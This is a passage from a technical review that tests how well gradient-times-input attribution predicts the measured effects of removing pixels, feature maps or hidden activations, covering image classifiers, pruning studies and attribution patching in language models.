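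Singla and colleagues also prove that first-order and second-order maps become nearly proportional when there are many classes and the network gives one class a probability close to 1. They tested this on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Once rescaled to equal size, the two maps were nearly identical for confident predictions and differed considerably for unconfident ones. A network with sigmoid units showed a similar trend. They conjecture that the second-order maps are more faithful when confidence is low, but they judged the maps by eye and didn't compare them with measured drops.

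Despite their result, the product can be inaccurate for confident predictions. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one scores 5 higher than the other, and removing a pixel makes the scores equal. The first-order estimate of the rise in the loss is 0.03 and the second-order estimate is 0.12, but the loss actually rises by 0.69. At high confidence the loss is nearly flat, so both derivatives at the image are tiny, however much the loss rises further away. Rescaling the maps also hides any error in the size of the estimates.

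The amount of computation is another obstacle. The second derivatives for all pairs of pixels form a table called the Hessian, which is too large to store for a photograph. Multiplying it by one chosen list of numbers takes about as long as computing a gradient, as Singla and colleagues point out, citing a 1994 result by Pearlmutter. One such multiplication gives the second-order correction for one pixel or one region. Correcting every pixel of a 224 by 224 picture this way takes 50,176 multiplications, which is more computation than measuring all the drops. For the loss of a ReLU network, the exact formula requires only the gradient of each class score, which takes 1,000 backward passes for ImageNet.

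For the effect of removing a single large region, multiplying the image by the gradient takes little compute, but measuring the effect directly takes even less because it needs only one forward pass.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad deals with gradients that differ between nearly identical pictures. It adds random noise to N copies of the picture and averages their gradients:

smoothed slope of pixel i = (1/N) × sum of ∂a/∂xᵢ over the N noisy copies

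Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image after seeing the derivatives change under noise too weak to notice. Singla and colleagues used 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 for their smoothed maps, so each map took 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

Averaging the gradient over enough noisy copies of the picture approximates the gradient of a smoothed activation, which is the activation's average over such copies. Multiplying this gradient by the pixel value gives a first-order estimate of how much the smoothed activation drops when the pixel is set to zero. If the noise changes the activation only a little, that drop can be close to the one measured in the original activation.

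Averaging can help a lot if the slope fluctuates rapidly. In the earlier example with 100 stretches, the slope on each is randomly −1 or 3, and the product uses only one of them. The mean slope is 1, and averaging over 25 stretches reduces the typical error from 2 to 0.4. But the noise changes all the pixels at once, so in a real picture the average also includes slopes that a pixel wouldn't have if its neighbours stayed the same.

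Noise doesn't help with saturation or thresholds that are far from the pixel's value. For min(x, 1) at x = 3, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 would have to lower x by more than 13 standard deviations to reach the sloping part, so the estimate stays at 0. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, the estimate stays at about 11. Stronger noise would reach these changes in slope but make the images less like the original.

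### Changing the backward pass or the training

Two recent papers try to make gradients steadier without averaging over many pictures. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) leaves the forward pass unchanged but softens the ReLUs in the backward pass. A ReLU with sum z multiplies the backward signal by sigmoid(z/0.3) instead of by 1 or 0. This factor is 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.97 at z = 1, so it reduces the signal through units that are barely on and lets some through units that are barely off. The method changes max-pooling layers in a similar way, and computing one modified gradient still takes one forward and one backward pass.

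He applied this to ResNet-50 and two other photograph classifiers. The modified gradients looked much more like recognisable objects than ordinary gradients, and changing a photograph in their direction produced visible features of the chosen class. He argues that the modified gradients may also reflect the network's decision more faithfully, but calls this theory preliminary and partly speculative. All his evidence is visual. He doesn't compare the results with measured drops, and he hasn't explored the method for networks with attention layers.

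The earlier examples suggest that the softened gradient wouldn't predict large changes well. For ReLU(x − 10) at 11, multiplying it by the pixel gives 10.6, compared with 11 without softening, while the measured drop is 1. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (2, 2), each pixel's score is about 0.0001. The softened slope depends only on the unit's sum at the image, whereas DeepLIFT's average slope also depends on the sum at the baseline. Softening can also make exact estimates inaccurate. A unit with a sum of 0.1 passes back only 58% of the signal, although its true slope is 1 for small enough changes to a pixel.

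Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change the network instead. They use adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered slightly to raise its error as much as possible. They also add a block that blurs the outputs of an early layer. For a single smooth unit, they prove that the change in the gradient between two pictures is at most proportional to the unit's curvature and the distance between the pictures. Like the curvature bound on the product's error, this bound doesn't cover the jumps in a ReLU's slope.

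The tests covered three image datasets and used the gradient alone and integrated gradients, but not the product of image and gradient. Adversarial training made the maps more stable when noise was added to the image, and the blurring made them more stable still. In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the gradient maps of the blurred networks the most comprehensible of three kinds, and 15% chose those of ordinary networks.

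Bhusal and colleagues included a removal test called ROAD, which removes pixels in the order of their scores and records how quickly the network's accuracy falls. A faster fall gives a higher result. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the result for gradient maps was 0.13 for the ordinary network, 0.13 with adversarial training, and 0.19 with both adversarial training and blurring. On the other two datasets, the results for the ordinary network and the one with blurring differed by at most 0.04. The test checks only whether a map ranks pixels in a useful order and would give the same result if every score were ten times too large, so it doesn't show whether a score predicts a pixel's measured drop.

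Getting steadier gradients this way also means training a different network. On ImageNette, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 96.3% to 70.8%, and adding blurring reduced it to 66.6%. Someone who wants to explain an existing classifier can't use this approach, because retraining would change the measured drops as well as the gradients.

### Passes per picture

The table lists the number of forward and backward passes needed for one activation and one 224 by 224 colour picture. A Hessian multiplication counts as one forward and one backward pass.

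| Method | What it estimates | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel occlusion | one-pixel drop, exactly | 50,177 | 0 |
| Image-times-gradient product | one-pixel drop | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon rule | the same as the product in ReLU networks | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | each pixel's share of the total change | 1, plus 1 per baseline | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | each pixel's share of the total change | usually 20–300 | usually 20–300 |
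| Second-order correction, every pixel | one-pixel drop | 50,177 | 50,177 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | slope of a smoothed activation | 50 | 50 |
| Softened ReLUs (Satkiewicz) | a modified slope | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient after special training (Bhusal and colleagues) | slope of the retrained network | 1 | 1 |

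## Experiments on small networks and image classifiers

The earlier examples show that the image-times-gradient product can be exact, several times too large, or of the wrong sign. To test its accuracy in trained networks, researchers have to remove pixels or units, measure the resulting change, and compare it with the estimate. They can check whether the estimates rank the pixels or units correctly, are proportional to the measured changes, or match them in size. In most experiments, researchers checked only the ranking, often because they wanted to know which parts of a network they could delete.

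### A network with four inputs

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error on its training examples without the unit, minus its error with the unit. Measuring this for n units and p examples takes a number of forward passes proportional to n × p. To avoid these passes, they attached a gate to each unit and used the derivative of the error with respect to the gate. For an input unit, this derivative is the input times the gradient of the network's error, rather than of an activation.

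One test of the estimate used a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The network learned ten patterns in which every input and every target was −1 or 1. Input A predicted the target perfectly, so the network needed no other input. The table gives averages over 100 training runs.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
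| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Measured relevance | 5.36 | negligible | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The estimate correctly singles out A, but its value for A is about twelve times too small. The weights are a worse guide, because B's weight is more than a third of A's even though removing B has little effect.

Some of this gap may come from the error function. Mozer and Smolensky trained the network on the squared error but computed the estimates from the linear error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between target and output. They don't explicitly say which error the measured values use, so the two rows may be in different units. The derivative also fluctuated strongly from step to step, so they used a running average over training as the estimate, with each new derivative weighted 20%.

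Saturation alone could produce a gap of this size. The units have S-shaped outputs between −1 and 1, and training continued until every output was close to its target, where the curve is nearly flat. For a tanh unit whose sum of 2.3 comes from a single input, the output is 0.98 and the slope is 0.039. Input times gradient predicts a drop of 0.09, but removing the input lowers the output by 0.98, eleven times as much.

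The squared error makes this worse, because its derivative is proportional to the remaining error and approaches zero as training succeeds. Mozer and Smolensky showed this with a network that had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. With the linear error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. This is the right order, because the rule gives the correct output in 15 of the 16 cases. With the squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly put the exception unit first. The network learned the exception last, so the remaining error was largest for that case and dominated the estimate.

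The estimates only need to rank units correctly to show which ones to delete. In another test, the network had to sort drawings of trains using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough for the task. Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly deleted the input with the smallest estimate and retrained the network. This left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas deleting inputs at random would leave one in 9.5% of runs.

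### Removing feature maps from photograph classifiers

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) made the same comparison in much larger networks. One was VGG-16, with 4,224 feature maps, which they had trained further to recognise 200 species of bird. They removed each feature map in turn, ran the network on all of the nearly 6,000 training photographs, and recorded how much the loss changed, which took about 25 million forward passes.

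To compute the estimate, they multiplied each output of a feature map by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output and averaged these products over the map's positions. They then took the absolute value of this average for each photograph and averaged the results over the photographs.

Both numbers are absolute changes in the loss, whereas the product for a pixel estimates a signed change in an activation. A feature map that raises the loss and one that lowers it by the same amount get the same score, so the results don't show whether the estimates have the right sign. Molchanov and colleagues used absolute values because training drives the average gradient towards zero. The signed products therefore nearly cancel over the training photographs, while their absolute values still differ between feature maps.

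The absolute value is also applied to the estimates before they are combined across photographs, but to the measured changes only afterward. If removing a feature map raises the loss on one photograph and lowers it equally on another, the measured changes cancel, but the estimated ones don't. Even perfect estimates for every photograph could therefore give an imperfect correlation.

Molchanov and colleagues compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They also tested Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990 that drops the first-order term and uses the second derivative.

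| Network and photographs | Product, within layers | Product, across layers | Product, across layers after rescaling | Second-order, within layers | Second-order, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
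| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The product ranks feature maps in the same layer fairly well, but its raw scores don't reliably show which layer matters more. One reason is that averaging over positions instead of adding puts large and small feature maps on different scales. Dividing each layer's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares mostly solved this problem. But on ImageNet, the size of the weights, which requires no gradient, predicted the measured order about as well within layers (0.57) and better across them (0.67).

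The correlation also varied with depth. In VGG-16 on the bird photographs, it was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the thirteenth, which is the last convolutional layer. One might have expected the estimate to be worst in the first layer, because a change there passes through the most ReLUs before it reaches the loss.

Among the 10% of feature maps with the lowest scores, the score followed the size of the map's outputs much more closely than it followed the size of the gradient. These maps already had small outputs, so setting them to zero is a small change, and a first-order approximation is most reliable for small changes.

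The second-order method took about 30 times as long as the product to score the feature maps, and three times as long in Molchanov and colleagues' full procedure of repeated scoring, deletion and retraining. They note that a better implementation might take only 50% longer than the product.

### Where to place the gate

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) got much higher correlations with a different estimate in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. They attached a gate to each feature map, summed the products of activation and gradient over all positions and a batch of photographs, and squared the sum. They compared this with the squared change in the loss when they removed the feature map, so the sign of the change is again lost.

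The rank correlation depended strongly on the gate's position. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which subtracts a feature map's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In ResNet-18, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the rank correlation for the first convolution of each block was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it.

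Molchanov and colleagues conclude that the normalisation strongly affects the estimate. This is probably because halving a feature map before the normalisation also halves its standard deviation, so the division cancels the change. The derivative with respect to the gate is then close to zero, even though fully closing the gate removes the map. This is an extreme case of saturation, in which the activation stays the same until the gate is almost fully closed.

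They then measured three larger networks on a few thousand ImageNet photographs. In DenseNet-201, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. Pearson's correlation, in the third column, is 1 if the estimates are exactly proportional to the measured values, apart from an added constant.

| Network | Rank correlation, within layers | Rank correlation, across layers | Pearson correlation, across layers | Rank correlation of the 2016 version, across layers |
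|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.287 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.798 | 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.967 | 0.472 |

The 2016 version fails on the two networks with connections that skip layers. Both versions multiply outputs or weights by gradients, so the difference comes from where each version takes the products and how it combines them.

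Molchanov and colleagues conclude from the Pearson correlations for ResNet and DenseNet that they can almost exactly predict the loss change for every unit. The correlations don't support so strong a claim. If every estimate were a twelfth of the true change, as for input A in the 1988 network, both correlations would still be 1. Squaring also gives the few largest changes most of the weight in a Pearson correlation. Estimates can put the units in nearly the right order without being close to proportional to the true changes, as for VGG11, where the rank correlation is 0.999 but the Pearson correlation is only 0.798.

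Molchanov and colleagues found that using second derivatives improved the estimates slightly. In ResNet-18, second derivatives raised the rank correlation across all layers from 0.924 to 0.957. The researchers could not compute them on ImageNet because the computation needed too much memory.

When Molchanov and colleagues deleted feature maps from ResNet-18 in an order fixed at the start, the network got worse much sooner than when they recomputed the order after every step. This happened whether they ordered the maps by measured changes or by estimates, so inaccurate slopes aren't the only cause. Removing some maps also changes what the others contribute.

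Pruning studies often report a network's accuracy after deletion and further training, but this is weak evidence about the estimate. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained 37,000 pruned models to test whether the measured loss right after deletion predicts accuracy after retraining. For ResNet-56, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 on photographs, Kendall's coefficient, another measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19. Because the measured loss predicted accuracy after retraining so poorly, high accuracy after retraining can't show that the estimate of that loss was accurate. The correlations in the table don't have this problem, because Molchanov and colleagues calculated them against measured loss changes.

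### Removing random sets of pixels

Ancona and colleagues compared the product with the measured drops in activation from removing pixels. They used Sensitivity-n, the property that the scores of any n pixels add up to the drop from removing them together. For each image, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels, zeroed each set, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the measured drops and the sums of the scores. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 images per dataset and repeated the test for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the pixels.

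At n = 1, this test compares each method directly with the measured one-pixel drop. One-pixel occlusion has a correlation of 1 there by definition, but in all of Ancona and colleagues' experiments this fell steadily as n grew. They plot the results as curves, without a table of values, and describe the main differences in words.

The product did best in a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 tanh units, which classified handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy. Its curve was closer to that of one-pixel occlusion than the curves of integrated gradients and the other gradient-based methods were. The researchers infer that the slope at the image was close to the average slope as a pixel is reduced to zero. This is plausible because each unit in the first hidden layer adds up 784 pixels, so setting one to zero usually moves the unit only a short way along its tanh curve.

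In a small network that classified film reviews from their words, all the methods gave the same results, and the correlation was close to 1 for almost every n. The network behaved almost like a weighted sum of the words, for which the product of input and gradient is exact.

The results were worse for Inception V3, a deep photograph classifier that labelled 95.9% of the test images correctly. Image times gradient and the other gradient-based methods often got the sign of the drop wrong, and their maps varied sharply between neighbouring pixels. The gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate rapidly, which would produce this kind of error.

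Like the correlations for feature maps, this test ignores the overall size of the estimates. Setting a pixel to zero made it mid-grey, and the results might differ for another baseline. For n above 1, the random sets of pixels are scattered over the whole image, so the test doesn't measure how well the summed products predict the effect of removing a connected region such as a face.

### Removing pixels in the order of their products

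Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) tested whether image times gradient finds the pixels a classifier needs in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*. They trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, ranked the pixels of each test image by several methods, and replaced the top-ranked pixels with the dataset's average value. They used the gradient of the loss, so the most negative products ranked highest. Accuracy was 99.95% on unaltered images, and the table gives the accuracy after the pixels were replaced.

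| Pixels replaced | Random order | Absolute gradient | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 95.5% | 74.1% | 56.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 67.1% | 43.5% | 22.0% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 55.3% | 43.0% | 21.9% |
| 90% | 94.6% | 53.7% | 34.8% | 20.4% |

Replacing pixels in the order of their products lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the replacements removed evidence for the right digit and also led the network to classify most of the altered images as the other one. The absolute gradient was much less effective because it doesn't distinguish pixels that support the right answer from pixels that oppose it, so the product's sign is useful for this task.

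Subramanian and colleagues also replaced the lowest-ranked pixels. When they ranked pixels by the product, the networks still classified 99.9% of images correctly with only two of the 784 pixels left, compared with 55.0% for two random pixels. This result is less impressive than it looks because the loss used for the ranking depends on the correct label, so the choice of which two pixels to keep can reveal that label.

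Replacing the lowest-ranked pixels could make the networks more accurate than they were on unaltered images, which is the anomaly in the paper's title. For networks trained on all ten digits, replacing the 10% of pixels that the product ranked lowest raised accuracy from 99.0% to 99.5%. To look for an explanation, Subramanian and colleagues also varied the replacement value. When they used the brightest value instead of the average, the plain gradient's ranking worked in reverse, and replacing its lowest-ranked pixels was what reduced accuracy. The first-order estimate explains this reversal. With baseline b, the predicted change is (x − b) times the derivative. If b is black, x − b is never negative, so the predicted change has the same sign as the derivative. If b is white, x − b is never positive, so the predicted change has the opposite sign. Ranking pixels by the gradient alone ignores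 whether the replacement makes them darker or brighter, so the ranking can't be right for both black and white replacements.

This experiment, too, tests only how the pixels are ranked. It also replaces many pixels at once, so it can't separate errors in the one-pixel estimates from the effects of interactions between pixels.

### A photograph of a fireboat

*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog based on Sundararajan and colleagues' work on integrated gradients, describes a well-known failure of image times gradient. An Inception network gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961 for a photograph of a fireboat. Multiplying each pixel value by the gradient of this probability and summing over all pixels gave only 0.000046. A map of the products highlighted pixels below a bridge, which have no obvious connection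 with the boat.

To find the reason, the researchers darkened the photograph in steps until it was black. The probability rose steeply with brightness at low levels but was almost flat above 20% of the original brightness. The gradient at the original photograph therefore reflects almost none of the rise.

Part of this failure comes from explaining a probability. The final softmax compresses the usual class scores into the range from 0 to 1, so the probability can be flat even when the scores are far from flat. Using the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability, undoes this compression. The derivative of the log-odds is the derivative of p divided by p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is 0.000039 here. The products for the log-odds therefore add up to 0.000046/0.000039, or about 1.2.

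The log-odds for the original image are ln(0.999961/0.000039), or about 10.2. If the probability for a black image is near zero, its log-odds are negative, so the measured drop is more than 10.2 and the products account for less than an eighth of it. This estimate is still far better than the one that uses the probability.

The example concerns the largest possible change, in which all pixels turn black together, so it doesn't show that the products are inaccurate for single pixels. If the probability hardly changes when the whole photograph loses half its brightness, it may well hardly change when one pixel turns black, and a product close to zero would then be accurate. The post doesn't include measurements of how much the probability drops when one pixel turns black, which could settle this.

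### Whether the product only redraws the image

The shapes in an image can make a map of the products look convincing even if the gradient is meaningless. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the learned weights of Inception V3 with random values, one layer at a time from last to first, and comparing the map at each stage with the original map.

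The outline of a bird remained visible in the products of image and gradient after several blocks of the network's layers were randomised. The rank correlation between the products' absolute values before and after randomisation also stayed high. But with the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second test, in which they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. The network was more than 95% accurate on its training images but no more accurate than chance on new ones. Its products for a handwritten zero had different signs from those of a properly trained network, but the digit was still plainly visible. They warn that someone who only looks at such a map could take it for a genuine explanation.

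*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that a digit 3 remains visible in the product of image and gradient for a network fitted to randomised data, and proposes a modified product that removes most of the digit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compares versions of integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. For a network trained on random labels, the maps made with the multiplication kept the digit's structure, while those made without it looked random.

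Pixels with a value of zero explain why absolute values and signed values give such different results. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are exactly zero, as in a typical handwritten digit on a black background, and two networks have unrelated gradients. Both maps are then zero at those pixels. With absolute values, the other 20% take the top ranks in both maps, and the rank correlation is 0.98. With signed values, they fall above or below the zeros at random, and the correlation is 0.

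A pixel that already equals the baseline has a measured drop of zero in every network, trained or random, so a map of exact drops for a random network would also leave the background blank and show the digit. Adebayo and colleagues' results therefore show that a recognisable picture is no evidence that image times gradient estimates the drop well, but they don't show that the estimate is bad.

Even without the multiplication, the result would still contain some information about the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that sums the ReLU outputs of a single convolutional layer with 3 by 3 windows. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine units whose windows include that pixel are on. In a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so the derivative is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes. The gradient alone therefore traces edges, even if the weights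 are random.

Ancona and colleagues defend the multiplication differently, arguing that it follows from what a contribution is. They compare the gradient to the return on the next dollar invested. Finding the contribution of the whole investment requires multiplying that return by the amount invested.

This argument shows which quantity to compute, but not whether the result is accurate in a network that isn't a weighted sum. The randomisation tests can't show this either, because a map only needs to change when the weights change to pass them. A map of random numbers, drawn again for each network, would pass.

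### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across them with attention layers, which multiply the values of units together. Because of these products, the slope can change even if no unit switches on or off, so the arguments about ReLU networks don't apply directly.

Recent experiments on such networks test properties other than the size of one-pixel estimates. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomisation test to the maps of a transformer named HiT, and finds that the maps change considerably when the weights are randomised. As with the older networks, this shows that the maps depend on the weights, but does not measure how closely they agree with occlusion.

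Feng and colleagues removed attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, from the transformer ViT-B/16. They compared ten versions with different heads removed. In 26 of the 45 possible pairs, the version with the lower loss before retraining was less accurate after retraining. This compares two measured quantities, so it doesn't test a gradient estimate. Bhusal and colleagues' 2026 removal test on image classifiers ranked pixels by the gradient alone or by integrated gradients. None of these results shows how closely image times gradient matches the measured drop for each pixel.

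Measuring that agreement would take little computing time. If a gradient takes as long as two forward passes, Kim and colleagues' timing for ViT-Base corresponds to about 160 forward passes a second. At that rate, removing 100 random pixels, one at a time, from each of 1,000 photographs would take about ten minutes. Computing the products for the same photographs would take 13 seconds.

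## The same estimate for hidden activations in language models

A language model computes many hidden activations before it predicts the next word, and researchers want to know which of them the prediction depends on. As with a pixel, they can change one activation, rerun the rest of the network and measure how much the prediction changes. The gradient estimates this change as it does for a pixel, because the activation is an input to the layers above it just as a pixel is an input to the first layer.

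### From pixels to hidden values

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small. Each layer reads these streams and adds its output to them. Attention heads produce part of this output by carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers produce the rest, working on one token at a time with neurons much like the hidden units in the earlier examples. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

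A common test prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The activation a that they explain is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If a head outputs the values h₁, h₂ and so on, setting all of them to zero has the estimate

predicted drop = sum of hⱼ × ∂a/∂hⱼ

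Zero is as arbitrary a baseline here as it is for pixels, and a head may never output zeros in normal use. Researchers therefore often replace the head's values with those it has on a second prompt, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to" at the end. The two prompts share nearly everything, including the fact that a name should come next, so the replacement changes only what depends on who gave the bag. Running the network with the replaced values is called activation patching. If h′ⱼ is a value from the second prompt, then

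measured effect = a(first prompt with h′ in place of h) − a(first prompt)

predicted effect = sum of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ) × ∂a/∂hⱼ

The gradient comes from the first prompt, the one the researcher alters. The estimate is the earlier formula with h′ as the baseline and the sign reversed, because it gives a change instead of a drop. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced it for language models under that name.

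You can alter either prompt, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Copying one head's values from the "Mary" prompt into the "John" prompt then changes the prediction to "Mary", but copying one head's values from the "John" prompt into the "Mary" prompt changes nothing, because the other head still produces "Mary".

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

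Attribution patching estimates every component's effect from three passes, a forward pass on each of the two prompts and a backward pass on the altered one. Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so measuring each head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of four forward passes, 30,000 times fewer. Replacing each head's values at all positions at once reduces activation patching to 1,200 forward passes, which is still 300 times as many as attribution patching.

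Single neurons are far more numerous. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron values for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Measuring them all is infeasible, especially since researchers usually want an average over many prompts.

The estimate fails completely for some choices of a. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that one such choice is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence is zero for the unaltered network and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum there, and every slope and every estimate is zero.

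### Agreement with measured effects

Nanda compared the two methods on IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small. His scatter plots show that the methods agree well for the outputs of heads, the quantities inside heads, and the outputs of whole layers except the first MLP layer. The estimates were poor for that layer and for the residual stream. He suspects that the first MLP layer helps represent which token is present. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason for the network to respond smoothly to values halfway between two of them.

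Syed and colleagues found weaker agreement in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They replaced connections, each of which is the part of one component's input that comes from a particular earlier component. The estimates explained 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), a correlation of about 0.52. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they take to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a slope can also be low just because the points scatter widely. For an ordinary least-squares line, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, so the ratio here is 0.531/0.52, or about 1. The estimates were therefore about as large as the measured effects overall but often differed from them on individual connections.

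They also used the estimates to find circuits, the small sets of connections that carry out a task. On two of three tasks, ranking connections by their estimates recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC, an automated search that uses measured patching. This is little evidence that the estimates match the measured effects, because ACDC uses the measured effects themselves and did worse on those two tasks.

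In more recent comparisons, agreement between the estimates and the measured effects ranges from near-perfect to none. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between attribution patching and the measured effects was 0.006. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the comparison in two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The estimates agreed with the measured effects in one model, but in the other, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089. For π0.5, changing the directions in an instruction had the largest positive estimated effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

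In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching was better than every other fast method they tried at locating the components with the largest effects. They compared only how the components were ranked, so their results don't show whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate. They expect the estimate to work best for small components such as neurons and attention heads, and recommend ordinary patching for whole layers.

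### Attention weights near zero or one

An attention head computes an attention score for each earlier token by taking the dot product of two lists of numbers, the query at the current position and the key at the earlier token's position. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is a sum of information from the earlier tokens, weighted accordingly.

If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid function of its score, which is nearly flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the weight is 0.001 on the first prompt, and the key from the second prompt raises the score by 8. The weight then rises to 0.749. The sigmoid's slope where the weight is 0.001 is 0.001 × 0.999, so the first-order prediction is a rise of only 0.008, which is more than 90 times too small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a small weight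 α becomes large only after its score has risen by about ln(1/α), which is 6.9 here. Before that point, the gradient gives little indication that the key matters.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the attention weights exactly and applying the linear approximation only to the rest of the network:

predicted effect = sum of (new weight − old weight) × ∂a/∂weight

If raising this weight by 1 would raise a by 2, and we ignore the small changes in the other weights, the corrected estimate is about 1.5 instead of 0.016. Recomputing the attention weights for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On a prompt where Pythia-12B had to name a city's country, plain attribution patching ranked some queries and keys far too low. The correction moved many of them close to their measured ranks. It doesn't help if the softmax is flat in a later head, because the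 estimate still uses the slope of that softmax.

### Effects that cancel

A component can influence the prediction directly, because the final layer reads the component's output from the residual stream, and indirectly, because the layers in between read it too. Suppose the direct effect on a is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the measured effect is 1. The gradient predicts the direct effect well because that effect involves little besides addition. But if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the measured effect.

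The second correction by Kramár and colleagues, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They add up the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which discards the sign of the effect, and divide by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any one of the other ten gives 0.1. The sum is 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. This matches the measured effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component would no longer rank among the unimportant ones.

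GradDrop corrected the plain estimate's worst rankings of neurons in Pythia-12B. In two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects is therefore a likely explanation for those two errors. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation would have to be between indirect routes.

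For a model with 36 layers, GradDrop takes 36 extra backward passes, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results. It is less useful for averages over many prompts, because two effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on the next. For averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend the attention correction without GradDrop for the parts of heads, and the plain estimate for neurons.

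### Normalisation layers

Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size, so the layer's input always has the same scale. The model usually subtracts the mean first, but this example omits that step. A stream of two numbers, (5, 0), has length 5 and becomes (1, 0). The activation is the first normalised number minus the second, so here it is 1. On the other prompt, the stream is (0, 5), which becomes (0, 1). Replacing the whole stream therefore changes the activation from 1 to −1, a measured effect of −2.

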